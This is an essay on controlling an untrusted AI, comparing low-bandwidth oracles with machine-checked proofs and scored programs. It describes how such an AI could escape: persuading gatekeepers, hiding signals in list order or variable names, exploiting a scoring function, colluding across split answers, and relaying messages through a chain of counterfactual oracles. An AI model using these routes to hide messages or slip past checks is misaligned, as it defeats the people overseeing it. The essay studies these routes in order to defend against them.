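# Bounded oracle answers compared with programs and proofs as the output of an untrusted AI

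## Two ways to take an answer from an AI that is not trusted

People can use an AI system they do not trust if they control the form of its answers and check them. Writers on AI safety proposed question-answering systems that can only answer yes or no or choose from a short list, which leaves little room for manipulation. Builders of systems that search for new mathematics and algorithms instead accept proofs and programs of any length, and use a second program to reject the bad ones.

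The generator is the AI system that produces the answers, proofs or programs. Neither approach needs it to be honest. It might be a capable system with its own aims, or only a language model that makes things up. One approach rations single words and the other accepts whole files, but much of their apparent disagreement about how much output is safe disappears if we count only the output that people still use after the check.

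### The oracle and its one exit

An oracle is an AI meant to affect the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied oracles as one way to control a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) uses the word more modestly, for any component that a larger system consults on a single subject. It counts computer algebra software, which differentiates, integrates and solves equations symbolically, as a primitive oracle for mathematics.

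An oracle is appealing partly because it is easier to specify than an AI that acts. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, points out that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a different autonomous AI, but they would all want the same oracle, one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Physical confinement is also fairly well understood. The paper describes a hypothetical oracle with no limbs or other moving parts, inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, with explosives around the cage and a concrete bunker around the explosives.

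None of this closes the answer channel, since somebody has to read the answers. According to the paper, a superintelligent oracle would use them for social engineering: it could find each reader's weak point, exploit rivalries within an institution, or offer to end poverty and disease in return for its release. The paper's evidence is an informal experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in a text conversation. The other players would receive ten dollars if they kept him in, but he persuaded them to let him out in three of five attempts. Five games with a small stake and a human playing the AI cannot establish how often such persuasion would succeed, but they are evidence against assuming that a forewarned gatekeeper will always refuse.

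Besides persuasion, the same paper mentions technology with undetectable "poison pills", meaning a design that works as promised and also does something else. The AI doesn't have to talk the reader into anything unusual, because the reader asked for the design and built it. So an answer can do harm by influencing whoever reads it or by being put into practice, and a precaution against one may do nothing about the other.

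*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) models an oracle that picks one output from a set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. The outputs o₁ to oₙ are harmless, and e is an answer that eventually leads to the oracle's release. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward and is clever enough to find e picks it. The paper assumes that such an e exists in order to plan for the worst case. In this model, there are two ways to prevent the oracle from choosing e. One is to remove the incentive, for instance by rewarding the oracle only on the rare occasions when an automatic system grades its answer and no human ever reads it. The other is to remove e from the set by letting the oracle choose only from a fixed list of permitted answers (a low-bandwidth oracle).

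Another obvious approach is to check the answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that humans could solve given enough time, then picking perhaps a thousand answers at random and testing those exhaustively. The checkers have to choose the sample after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that can tell which questions are tests may answer them differently. Such a sample gives a good estimate of how often the oracle is wrong, but it is a poor defence against a single well-placed bad answer. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of a thousand will miss it about 99 times in 100, and in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model one such answer is enough. Checking would have to cover every answer to be a defence, which is too much work for people, so a machine has to do it.

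### Propose, check, keep

For some questions, a machine can check the answer. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, start from the observation that many mathematical problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to evaluate. For example, nobody may be able to find the largest set of points that obeys some rule, but a few lines of code can confirm that a given set obeys the rule and count its points.

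Discovery systems exploit this gap with a loop. A language model proposes a candidate, and a checker, a program that accepts or rejects outputs by fixed rules, examines it. The system stores candidates that pass and drops those that fail, then shows the model some of the better stored ones and asks for an improvement. In FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues built, the failures include programs that run too long, use too much memory or return something invalid. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later system of the same name. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division of labour in that system, where the model generates variations and a deterministic piece of code, usually written by the user, evaluates them.

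Systems that write formal proofs, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, also depend on a checker, but theirs returns pass or fail instead of a score. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) compares the two methods. In program search, a function V gives each program p a number, and the search looks for the p with the highest V(p). In proof search, the goal is to find any certificate π for a theorem T such that Verifier(π, T) = 1. Once the verifier returns 1, the question is settled, and a longer or more elegant proof would not change the result. A high V(p) means only that p did better on this measure than the other programs tried so far. The paper also points out that both methods are limited to domains for which somebody can write an evaluator. There is no evaluator for a question like "Will this policy work?", although an oracle could still be asked.

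### What the two kinds of output look like

Lean is a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant, that is, software for writing mathematical proofs in a form that a machine can check. One of the smallest theorems in it, from Diehl, in *Proving Trivial Theorems in Lean*, is that any proposition implies itself:

```lean
theorem self_implies_self (p : Prop) :
    p → p := fun h => h
```

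The first line names the theorem and introduces `p`, an arbitrary proposition. The statement, `p → p`, comes next. Everything after `:=` is the proof, a function that takes evidence `h` for `p` and returns `h`. To check the proof, Lean works out that the function turns evidence for `p` into evidence for `p`, and compares that with the statement. The same function would fail as a proof of `p → q`, because `h` is evidence for `p`, not `q`.

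That function is the proof object, a complete formal proof written as data that a program can check step by step. People seldom write proof objects for real theorems by hand. They use tactics, commands that search for a proof and construct the object along the way. *Introduction to Lean*, a set of course notes, shows how to print the object a tactic has constructed. The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks whether a proof object proves its statement. Because the kernel checks the object every tactic produces, bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the whole system, according to the Lean Language Reference, the official manual. The search can therefore be arbitrarily large and unreliable. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, give this combination of a small trusted kernel and untrusted proofs as the reason Lean suits mathematics done by AI. The kernel is also small enough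 for outsiders to write their own version and check exported proofs independently, as *What is the kernel?* explains.

The other kind of output is a program that earns a score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave FunSearch the cap set problem: collect as many vectors as possible, with entries 0, 1 and 2, so that no three of them add up to zero when each coordinate counts modulo 3. A short scoring function for it, with a program that a generator might submit below it, could read:

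```python
from itertools import combinations, product

def evaluate(points, n):          # written by the user
    chosen = set(points)
    for p in chosen:
        if len(p) != n or any(x not in (0, 1, 2) for x in p):
            return 0
    for a, b in combinations(chosen, 2):
        third = tuple((-x - y) % 3 for x, y in zip(a, b))
        if third in chosen:
            return 0
    return len(chosen)

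def solve(n):                     # written by the generator
    return list(product((0, 1), repeat=n))
```

Any two vectors form a forbidden triple with exactly one third vector. The scoring function computes that third vector for each pair in the set. If it finds any of these vectors in the set, it returns 0; otherwise it returns the number of vectors in the set. The submitted program returns every vector made of 0s and 1s. With n = 2 these are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and the score is 4. Adding (2,2) would drop the score to 0, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) sum to zero modulo 3. With n = 8 the program returns 256 vectors, and the function checks all 32,640 pairs.

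Those 256 vectors are a witness, meaning an object whose required property a program can check directly. Anyone with the list can repeat the check without seeing `solve`. But the score doesn't show whether `solve` works for n = 9. Showing that it works for every n takes an argument that the scoring function does not contain: three different vectors of 0s and 1s disagree in some coordinate, and there they sum to 1 or 2.

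A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, against which someone can check a proof. In this example, the rule about triples plus the requirement that it hold for every n would be a specification, and `evaluate` tests part of it. Users who have only a scoring function get an answer that scores well on whatever the function measures. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports a case from geometry in which the researchers wanted a formula that ranks the stages of a procedure by the shape of what remains. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve instead produced formulas that exploited a count of the steps taken so far, which the test data happened to include.

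*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve cannot modify the user's evaluation function, but that some of its programs still raise their score by returning an unexpected type of data. The `evaluate` function in the code above would be easy to exploit this way. If `solve` returned objects that behave like vectors except that their equality test always returns false, a million copies of one vector would count as a million different vectors.

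The trusted base of a check is everything that must work correctly for its result to be valid. For the cap set score, it includes the scoring function, the Python interpreter and whatever prevents the submitted program from interfering with either. For a Lean proof, it includes the kernel, the logic it implements and the computer that runs it. It also includes the human judgement that the formal statement expresses what its author meant, because no kernel can check that. How much care is needed depends on where the proof came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones designed to mislead, and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

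### Three places to measure an output

One can measure the size of the output that enters the checker, the size of the result that leaves it, and the size of what people or machines still use afterwards, called the retained output.

| Output | Enters the checker | Leaves the checker | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, deleted after the check | the whole proof | accept or reject | the fact that the statement holds |
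| Proof that mathematicians study | the whole proof | accept or reject | the whole proof |
| Program that looks for a witness | the program and what it returns | a score | the witness |
| Program put to work on new inputs | the program and its test results | a score | the whole program |

In Lean, a million-character proof and a million-character program are the same sort of text. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains that the kernel does not distinguish between proving a theorem and defining an object of the matching type, and the proof of `p → p` above is a function like any other. But nobody has to run the proof or read it. Once the kernel has accepted it, the user can delete the file and keep only the fact that the statement they chose has been proved. To schedule jobs or pack containers with the program, the user has to keep all million characters and run them on inputs that the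 test never included. A program kept because it scored well, without a proof of how it behaves elsewhere, is a heuristic program, and it is where the "poison pill" of the oracle literature would fit most easily.

The third row of the table lies in between and is common in practice. Georgiev and colleagues mostly ran AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, where each generated program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and is given that object's score. The resulting programs are hard to interpret, but this matters little for the mathematics, because the object can be studied without understanding the program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues, by contrast, count it as an advantage of FunSearch that it yields a program and not just a list of vectors, since experts can read the program for ideas and engineers can deploy it. Both preferences are reasonable, but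 keeping the program means keeping far more of what an untrusted generator wrote.

Even if only a small output is kept, the checker has to process everything the AI sends, and all of that input is an opportunity to attack it, including the parts that will be deleted. Lean files, for example, can contain code that runs while Lean builds them. The Lean Language Reference warns that building a determined attacker's library without further protection can compromise the user's machine, after which no later check can be trusted.

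If the checker works correctly, the generator's influence depends on what the user keeps. The manual proves 1 + 1 = 2 twice, once with the command `rfl` and once with the command `decide`. A generator could in principle use the choice between them to signal something to whoever reads the file. A user who keeps only the verdict learns that 1 + 1 = 2, but not which command the generator chose.

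## Counting what an answer can carry

A generator that may prove 1 + 1 = 2 with either `rfl` or `decide` has two possible outputs, so its choice can carry one bit. In general, the bandwidth of an output is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs the generator could have given.

| Permitted output | Different outputs | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of four options | 4 | 2 |
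| A probability in whole per cent | 101 | about 6.7 |
| A file of 10,000 bytes | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 80,000 |

These figures are the most that each output could carry. Typical text and code carry much less, because a reader can guess much of them in advance. After `for i in range` in Python, for example, the next character is almost certainly an opening bracket. Similarly, an oracle that answers yes 99 times in 100 conveys about 0.08 bits per answer on average, although each answer could carry one bit. But these averages assume that the generator writes in the usual way. An untrusted generator may choose unusual outputs on purpose, so the maximum is the only safe figure. Users can lower the maximum by enforcing a format. If the checker rejects any file with characters other than line breaks and the 95 printable ASCII characters, 10,000 bytes can carry about 65,850 bits.

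### What a short list guarantees

Suppose the generator must choose one of k options, and option i would cause harm with probability hᵢ if the readers received it. The average of these probabilities is

p = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ) / k.

None of the hᵢ is negative, so none can exceed their sum, which is k × p. The worst option therefore causes harm with probability at most k × p.

If p is one in a million, a malicious choice among four options causes harm with probability at most four in a million. With 10 bits, or 1,024 options, the bound is about one in a thousand. With 20 bits, or 1,048,576 options, k × p is about 1.05, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. A better calculation can't tighten the bound, since all the harm might come from a single option. A list of a million options also has a p of one in a million if one is certain to cause harm and the rest are harmless.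 Armstrong and O'Rourke plan for this worst case, in which a single answer frees the oracle.

The bound holds even if the generator has information that its users lack, such as which option is dangerous today, and chooses accordingly. In every situation, its chance of causing harm is at most the sum of the chances for all the options, and the average of these sums over all situations is again k × p.

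It requires somebody to know p, which is hard. To be 95% confident from trials alone that p is below one in a million, someone would need about three million random picks from the list without any harm. Readers must also react to each answer in the same way whether it was picked at random or by the AI. People might ignore an investment fund that a colleague picked with dice but put their savings into the same fund if a superintelligence picked it. So p has to be the average harm of the options when readers believe that the AI chose them.

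A decision rule called quantilization has a closely related guarantee. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for agents whose stated goal leaves out something their operators care about, such as a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those of human demonstrators, ranks them by the stated goal and draws one at random from the top fraction q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result that a q-quantilizer picks any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Its chance of causing harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's. If the base distribution chooses evenly among k options and q is 1/k, the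 top fraction contains only the highest-ranked option, and the bound is k × p as before.

Larger values of q offer a compromise. For example, an untrusted generator could rank 1,000 options and a trusted program could draw one at random from the top 100. Even if the generator ranked the most harmful options highest, the chance of harm would be at most 10 × p, compared with 1,000 × p if it chose alone. This works for questions with many good answers, but if only one answer is right, the draw misses it at least 99 times in 100.

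The base distribution can also be a problem in practice. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and video pinball. They did better on all three than agents that maximised the stated goal, but somewhat worse on the car and pinball tasks than agents that imitated the demonstrations. Pinball was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and learned an approximation of the ideal rule. With a short list, users can write out every option and draw from them exactly, so p is the only quantity they have to estimate.

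### Several answers, delays and refusals

A generator that answers m questions with k options each chooses among kᵐ possible sequences. Ten answers with four options each come to 20 bits. If p, the average chance of harm from a whole sequence, is one in a million, the bound is already useless.

This is the right count when answers can work together. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that answers that are safe individually may not be safe in pairs, and two 5-bit answers that each give half of a solution amount to one 10-bit answer. If answers can do harm only individually, the risks merely add up. With a p of one in a million per answer, the ten answers then cause harm with probability at most 10 × 4 × p, or 40 in a million.

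Anything else the readers can observe also counts. If the generator may refuse to answer, a yes-or-no question has three possible outcomes, or 1.6 bits. If it can also respond at any time within a minute, and the readers can time the response to the second, there are 3 × 60 = 180 outcomes, or 7.5 bits. A separate program can remove the timing information by holding every response until the minute is over. The program can also replace each refusal with a fixed answer from the list, or the users can count refusal as a third option.

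### Choices that a check ignores

An oracle that types its answer can write "yes" in eight ways and "no" in four by varying the capitals. If the check ignores capitals, the oracle has twelve possible outputs, though its users may have counted two. Capitalization is then a free choice: the generator can vary it without affecting the result of the check.

Longer outputs allow many more free choices. Suppose the generator returns a list of 52 suppliers that meet some requirement, and the checker tests each supplier in turn. The list passes in any order, and 52 items have 52! orders, about 8 × 10⁶⁷. The order can therefore carry about 226 bits, enough for a 45-letter message at 5 bits per letter. The sender and receiver only have to agree beforehand on how to number the orders.

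Programs have free choices in their names, comments and layout. Ten variable names, each from a list of a thousand common words, carry about 100 bits. A comment can carry as much as the permitted size of the file allows. Even this small function has several free choices:

```python
def add(pear, apple):    # adds two numbers
    return apple + pear
```

A canonical form is a single agreed way of writing each answer. A trusted program reads what the generator sent, writes the same answer in the canonical form, and throws the original away. For the list of suppliers it only has to sort the names, which removes all 226 bits. For the function, it can delete the comment and rename the inputs in the order in which they appear:

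```python
def add(v0, v1):
    return v1 + v0
```

One free choice remains, because `v0 + v1` would give the same sum. The trusted program may swap the two only if the inputs are certain to be numbers, because in Python `+` also joins text, and the order of the text matters. For larger programs, no tool can remove every such choice, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always compute the same thing.

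Sorting also leaves the generator free to choose between answers with different contents. If 100 suppliers meet the requirement and the user asks for any 52 of them, the choice of which 52 can carry about 96 bits. The user could ask for the 52 cheapest instead, which fixes the answer apart from ties. But the checker then has to look at suppliers that aren't on the list to confirm that the generator didn't leave out a cheaper one.

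### Traits that pass through filtered data

A free choice has an effect only if someone or something responds to it. Few people would notice a pattern in the order of a list, but a language model trained on thousands of lists might pick it up. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

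Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) have since repeated the experiment with freely downloadable models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. A filter rejected everything except correctly formatted numbers. They kept 10,000 of each teacher's 30,000 completions and used them to train a "student", which started as a copy of the same model. They trained a control student on numbers from a model without the instruction, then asked both students to name their favourite animal.

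The original finding held up, but not for every trait or model. The effects were largest for politicians, whom the researchers tested in addition to animals. One student of the model Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its completions, compared with about 0.06% for its control. For elephants, dogs and tigers, the students named the animal less often than the control did. Students of another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. A simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's number sequences from the control sequences scored 0.53 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a filter that judged sequences in the same way would be nearly useless.

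van der Weijden and colleagues expected shorter numbers to weaken the effect, because a single digit can carry only 3.3 bits and a number from 0 to 999 can carry 10. Instead the effect grew as the numbers got shorter, for every animal but the panda. This is compatible with the bit count. Ten thousand completions of up to ten digits each can carry more than 300,000 bits, while naming one animal out of ten takes 3.3. Restricting each item does little if the receiver collects thousands of them.

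How the numbers carry the preference is not settled. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number in the training data with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher had started a sequence with each number. Students of small Pythia models still acquired 40 to 92% of the effect, and students of OLMo models 5 to 36%. Sorting each sequence, the obvious canonical form for a list, would not change such frequencies.

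Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Their explanation was that training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction. Tang and colleagues found that transfer doesn't require a shared starting model, but is usually much weaker without one. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students had a stronger preference than any control student, compared with only 19% when the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data. Among the students that beat every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points with the same model and 0.8 with different models.

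The training method matters too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched its training prompt, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

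Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect is typically absent when all the weights are trained, but that penalizing changes to the model can bring it back. More data made the effect stronger. Tang and colleagues, however, observed it after training all the weights of one small model. The effect is therefore fragile, but developers who train on an untrusted model's output shouldn't assume it will be absent.

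The same thing can happen with ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), the teacher wrote faithful paraphrases of existing texts, and students based on the same model picked up its preference from the wording. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to it and by 18.1 when they contradicted it. A filter that checks each paraphrase for accuracy would pass them all. The paper suggests tracking which model produced the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

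The evidence is thinner for programs. Cloud and colleagues included code among their training data and misaligned behaviour among their traits, but van der Weijden and colleagues did not repeat that part. They tried chess moves instead and found a weaker effect than with numbers. These experiments matter to a developer who collects thousands of accepted programs and trains a model on them, but they don't concern a person who reads one proof or runs one program. For that developer, all the text of the programs is retained output, including the free choices that the checker ignored.

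### Limiting the problem solver instead of its answers

Developers could limit how much information a system contains instead of limiting what comes out of it. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed this for a future in which AI systems can build better ones but nobody understands how they work inside. MDL stands for minimum description length, the size of the shortest description that specifies the system.

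Developers would ask an existing AI to build the smallest system that can still learn a broad range of tasks, instead of the most capable one. Such a system would contain few facts about the world, because facts take up space and someone can teach them later. However intelligent it was, it couldn't work out missing facts such as whether its users speak English or Chinese. Drexler argues that specific plans for acting on the outside world need many such facts, so the smallest learner would lack such plans too.

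The developers would then teach copies of this learner one specialty each, such as proving theorems or designing circuits, from material they had audited. They could restart each specialist from a saved state before every task so that it couldn't accumulate information across tasks. If they wanted to keep its theorems or designs, they could store them in a canonical form, which Drexler notes can reduce their information content.

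The k × p bound doesn't help here, because even a 100-byte program is one of 2⁸⁰⁰ possibilities. Drexler relies instead on what a small system is likely to leave out. What it leaves out depends on how hard the AI that builds it tries to make it small. Developers can measure the system's size, but in general they cannot prove that no shorter system would work. If it is 1,000 bits longer than necessary, the AI may have had up to 1,000 bits of free choice in building it.

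Drexler considers the objection that a hostile system might hide its plans in parts that the task needs. He replies that the process could build fresh, compact parts with the same function, and that nobody has to understand a needlessly complicated structure to discard it. He also suggests starting the process from an earlier version of the AI, from before it became a problem. That is reasonable if such a version exists, as Drexler explicitly assumes, but it doesn't help someone whose only available generator is already untrusted.

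The proposal leaves open how to measure the length of a description. Drexler would allow descriptions to call algorithms from a library, including opaque ones. An algorithm of any size would then add only the bits needed to give its number in the library, which is 10 bits if the library holds 1,024 algorithms. He also leaves open how much a specialist could infer from what it was taught, and at what point a tool becomes a dangerous agent. FHI, the Oxford institute that published the report, called the range of safe applications an open question. Drexler accepts that these techniques cannot ensure safety, because developers could combine individually harmless specialists into a dangerous system.

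## Letting the AI choose only from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle may still have escape as a goal, but it can only choose answers from a list, L, and its users have made sure that none of those answers would let it escape.

### From the list to the reward

Users can draw up L by writing out the answers and examining each one. To allow more general answers, they can instead estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do serious harm, and permit every shorter message. If K is 6 bits, for example, the oracle may send any string of up to 5 bits. Because it also chooses the length, it has 63 options, counting the empty string, which is almost 6 bits of choice. If every message must have exactly 5 bits, it has 32 options.

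K is hard to estimate because the effect of a message depends on what it refers to. A five-bit answer can do little harm if it picks one of 32 restaurants, but a great deal if it picks one of 32 military plans. Users would therefore have to estimate K separately for each question by looking at what the answers mean, which a simple limit on length was supposed to make unnecessary.

The oracle also needs a reason to pick a useful answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a list of companies on a stock exchange, where the users want to know which stock will do best over the next week. The oracle names a company, the users act on the answer, and a week later they pay a reward of

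R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the chosen one. With 1,000 companies, the best stock earns a reward of 1, the tenth best earns about 0.99 and the worst earns 0.

The episode then ends, and the oracle's objective must not depend on anything that happens later. Otherwise the oracle might spread a dangerous message over several answers.

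The formula rewards the oracle for the rank of its choice, regardless of how the choice came to rank so high. The oracle earns the full reward for choosing a stock that gains 1% if every other stock falls by half. If naming some company on the list would set off a crash that this company survived best, the oracle would have a reason to name it. The reward doesn't discourage such answers, so the users have to keep them off the list.

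Armstrong has also described a "confirmed selective oracle", which works in nearly the same way. The users ask which of 1,000 stocks will rise most over the coming year. At the end of the year they enter the rank of the stock the oracle chose, and the oracle's only objective is to make that number as small as possible. The users don't have to define truth or accuracy for it. But an AI with this objective would do best by taking control of whatever enters the number. Armstrong therefore requires strict physical containment, with no clarifying questions and very little observation of the oracle. The users must also reset it completely between questions, and its copies must not share a lasting goal.

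### When the answer changes the outcome

People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before they score it, so the answer can affect the score. Suppose stock A would rise by 5% next week if the oracle said nothing, B by 3% and C by 1%. If naming a stock prompts investors to buy it and adds one percentage point, A is still the best answer, because B would rise by only 4% if named, and C by 2%. If naming a stock adds ten points, whichever stock the oracle names will rise the most. All three answers then earn the full reward, and an oracle with aims of its own can pick C without losing any reward.

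Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if answering it leaves the best answer the same. They add a blank answer ∅ to the list, which stands for saying nothing, and require that

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)).

Argmax means the answer o′ with the highest expected reward. The left side is the best answer if the oracle stays silent, and the right side is the best answer if it speaks. With a one-point effect, both sides are A. With a ten-point effect, the left side is still A, but the right side could be any of the three answers. This design works worst for questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

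The condition allows the answer to have some effect. It is also hard to test, because users never see both what happens after the answer and what would have happened without it.

### Scoring a research project against a random one

Some answers have no obvious score. If the users ask which research project on a list is most likely to succeed and then fund the one the oracle names, they have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding another project, picked at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The judgement can be entirely subjective, because a capable enough oracle could predict what its judges will think.

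Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles and gave a simpler version of this example with a million projects on AI safety. The oracle earns its reward if, after a year, the judges prefer its project to the random one. With N projects, the one that would rank r-th is better than N − r of the other N − 1, so it wins the comparison with probability

(N − r) / (N − 1).

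This is the same formula used for ranking stocks. The users fund only two projects, but the oracle has the same incentive on average as if they had funded and ranked all one million.

The calculation assumes that the judges are fair, but they might think better of a project because they know the oracle chose it, or give its team more help. One contest entry avoids this by having the oracle rank a million experiments in advance. A program picks three at random, and people run these and rank the results before seeing the oracle's ranking. The oracle earns its reward only if its ranking of the three agrees with theirs. The program then reveals the oracle's top ten in random order and deletes the rest of the ranking. Shuffling removes about 22 bits of information, but the choice of ten experiments from a million can still carry about 178.

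### Safe answers that are dangerous together

In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, users are confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which take 10 bits to specify. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle then picks from 32 individually safe answers, but each could supply half of a dangerous message. The oracles wouldn't have to communicate if each could work out which message the other would aim for. When the users read the two halves together and release the oracles, both oracles earn more than they would have by answering honestly.

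The solution is to check the first half of the answer and settle the first oracle's reward before running the second oracle. Suppose one of a pipeline's 1,024 sections is leaking. The first oracle names one of 32 stretches of pipe, and engineers test the pressure there. If they find a leak, they reward the oracle, shut it down and ask the second oracle to name one of the 32 sections in that stretch. If they don't, the first oracle earns nothing and the second never runs. Only one stretch can pass the test, so the first oracle cannot both pass it and choose which half-message to send.

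The same method fails for a combination lock with 1,024 codes. Nobody can test half a code, so the users need both answers before they can score either, and the oracles can cooperate. Low-bandwidth oracles are therefore best for questions that users can break into small parts and verify one part at a time. But if each part takes a year to verify, as in the research example, ten parts take ten years.

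### Long answers from a counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, may give answers of any length. Its safety depends on its having nothing to gain from the people who read them. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0 before anyone sees its answer. With some small probability, however, an "erasure" occurs: the answer goes to an automatic system instead, which waits for the outcome, scores the answer and never shows it to anyone. The reward is

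R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is the score.

A suitable score is −(F − o)², the negative squared difference between the answer and the actual value, which the oracle maximises by giving its honest expectation. If a share price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 loses 25 points on average, while an answer of 10 or 20 loses 50. The scores for several questions can be added, so the oracle can answer many at once.

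The automatic system must be impossible to manipulate and able to find out the truth. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody would test the treatment after an erasure. People also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer.

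Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this design on a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. After an erasure, company i made a profit of 26 − i. If people saw the prediction, they reacted to it, and the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted one. For example, if a company would have made 6 after an erasure and people saw a prediction of 6, it made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero after erasures but not on the predictions that people saw.

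If the researchers had trained the network to match the profits that followed its published predictions, the correct prediction for the same company would have been 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would have been right only because publishing it had raised the profit by 75%. The experiment shows that the counterfactual reward teaches a network to leave its own influence out of its predictions. It did not test the low-bandwidth oracle, and because the network had no means of manipulating anyone, the result is not evidence that a capable counterfactual oracle would be safe.

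The contest also revealed a flaw in the counterfactual design. One entrant suggested asking the oracle to predict the most useful message that people would write to their past selves after a week in which nobody had seen its answer. If a hostile AI took over during that week, it would write the message, and the oracle would predict it accurately. Several oracles with overlapping prediction periods could pass on such a message from much further in the future. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong reported giving $150 to the contributor who found this "bucket chain". Contributors proposed to stop using oracles for N days whenever one that predicts N days ahead has an erasure. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI that arose within a single oracle's period could still send a message.

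### What people wanted to ask

Armstrong's main prizes were $350 for the best question for a counterfactual oracle and $350 for the best question for a low-bandwidth oracle. The best counterfactual entries asked the oracle what people would have produced, such as the best research posts of a future period, if they had done some difficult work themselves. Two entries shared the low-bandwidth prize. Wei Dai's would have the oracle predict where the police could find evidence of the most serious crime in progress. William_S's would have it pick the most useful line of criticism of a plan for building safe AI, with a random line of criticism for comparison.

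The contest collected ideas without testing them, but the entries show what interested readers expected from a short answer and how loosely they used the word "low". The sizes in this table are only examples, because most entries did not specify any.

| Entry | What the oracle picks | Example list | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan criticism | a line of criticism | 32 lines | 5 |
| Bug finder | a place in a program and a type of bug | 1 million places, 4 types | about 22 |
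| Crime prediction | a place on Earth and where to look there | squares of 100 by 100 metres, 8 kinds of place | about 39 |
| New material | seven substances with a percentage for each | 1,000 substances, 1 to 99% | about 104 |
| Evacuation before a disaster | a set of neighbourhoods | any subset of 1,000 | 1,000 |

Besides the number of bits, another important difference is whether people can check the answer before acting on it. When the bug finder points to a place in the code, experts look there and see whether the bug exists. Once they understand the bug, they no longer need the oracle's answer. With an evacuation, people have to act before anyone can check the answer.

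The oracle's reward for the new material would depend on the auction price of the rights to it. Another contributor pointed out that the oracle could then get the highest reward by inventing something so dangerous that governments would outbid each other to keep others from getting it. A list of harmless ingredients doesn't rule this out, since the danger would come from combining them.

Some entrants tried to get around the difficulty of estimating K. One proposed asking the oracle for the smallest number of bits with which it could do significant harm if it were malevolent, but a malevolent oracle would have a strong incentive to exaggerate this number.

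### What a list cannot prevent

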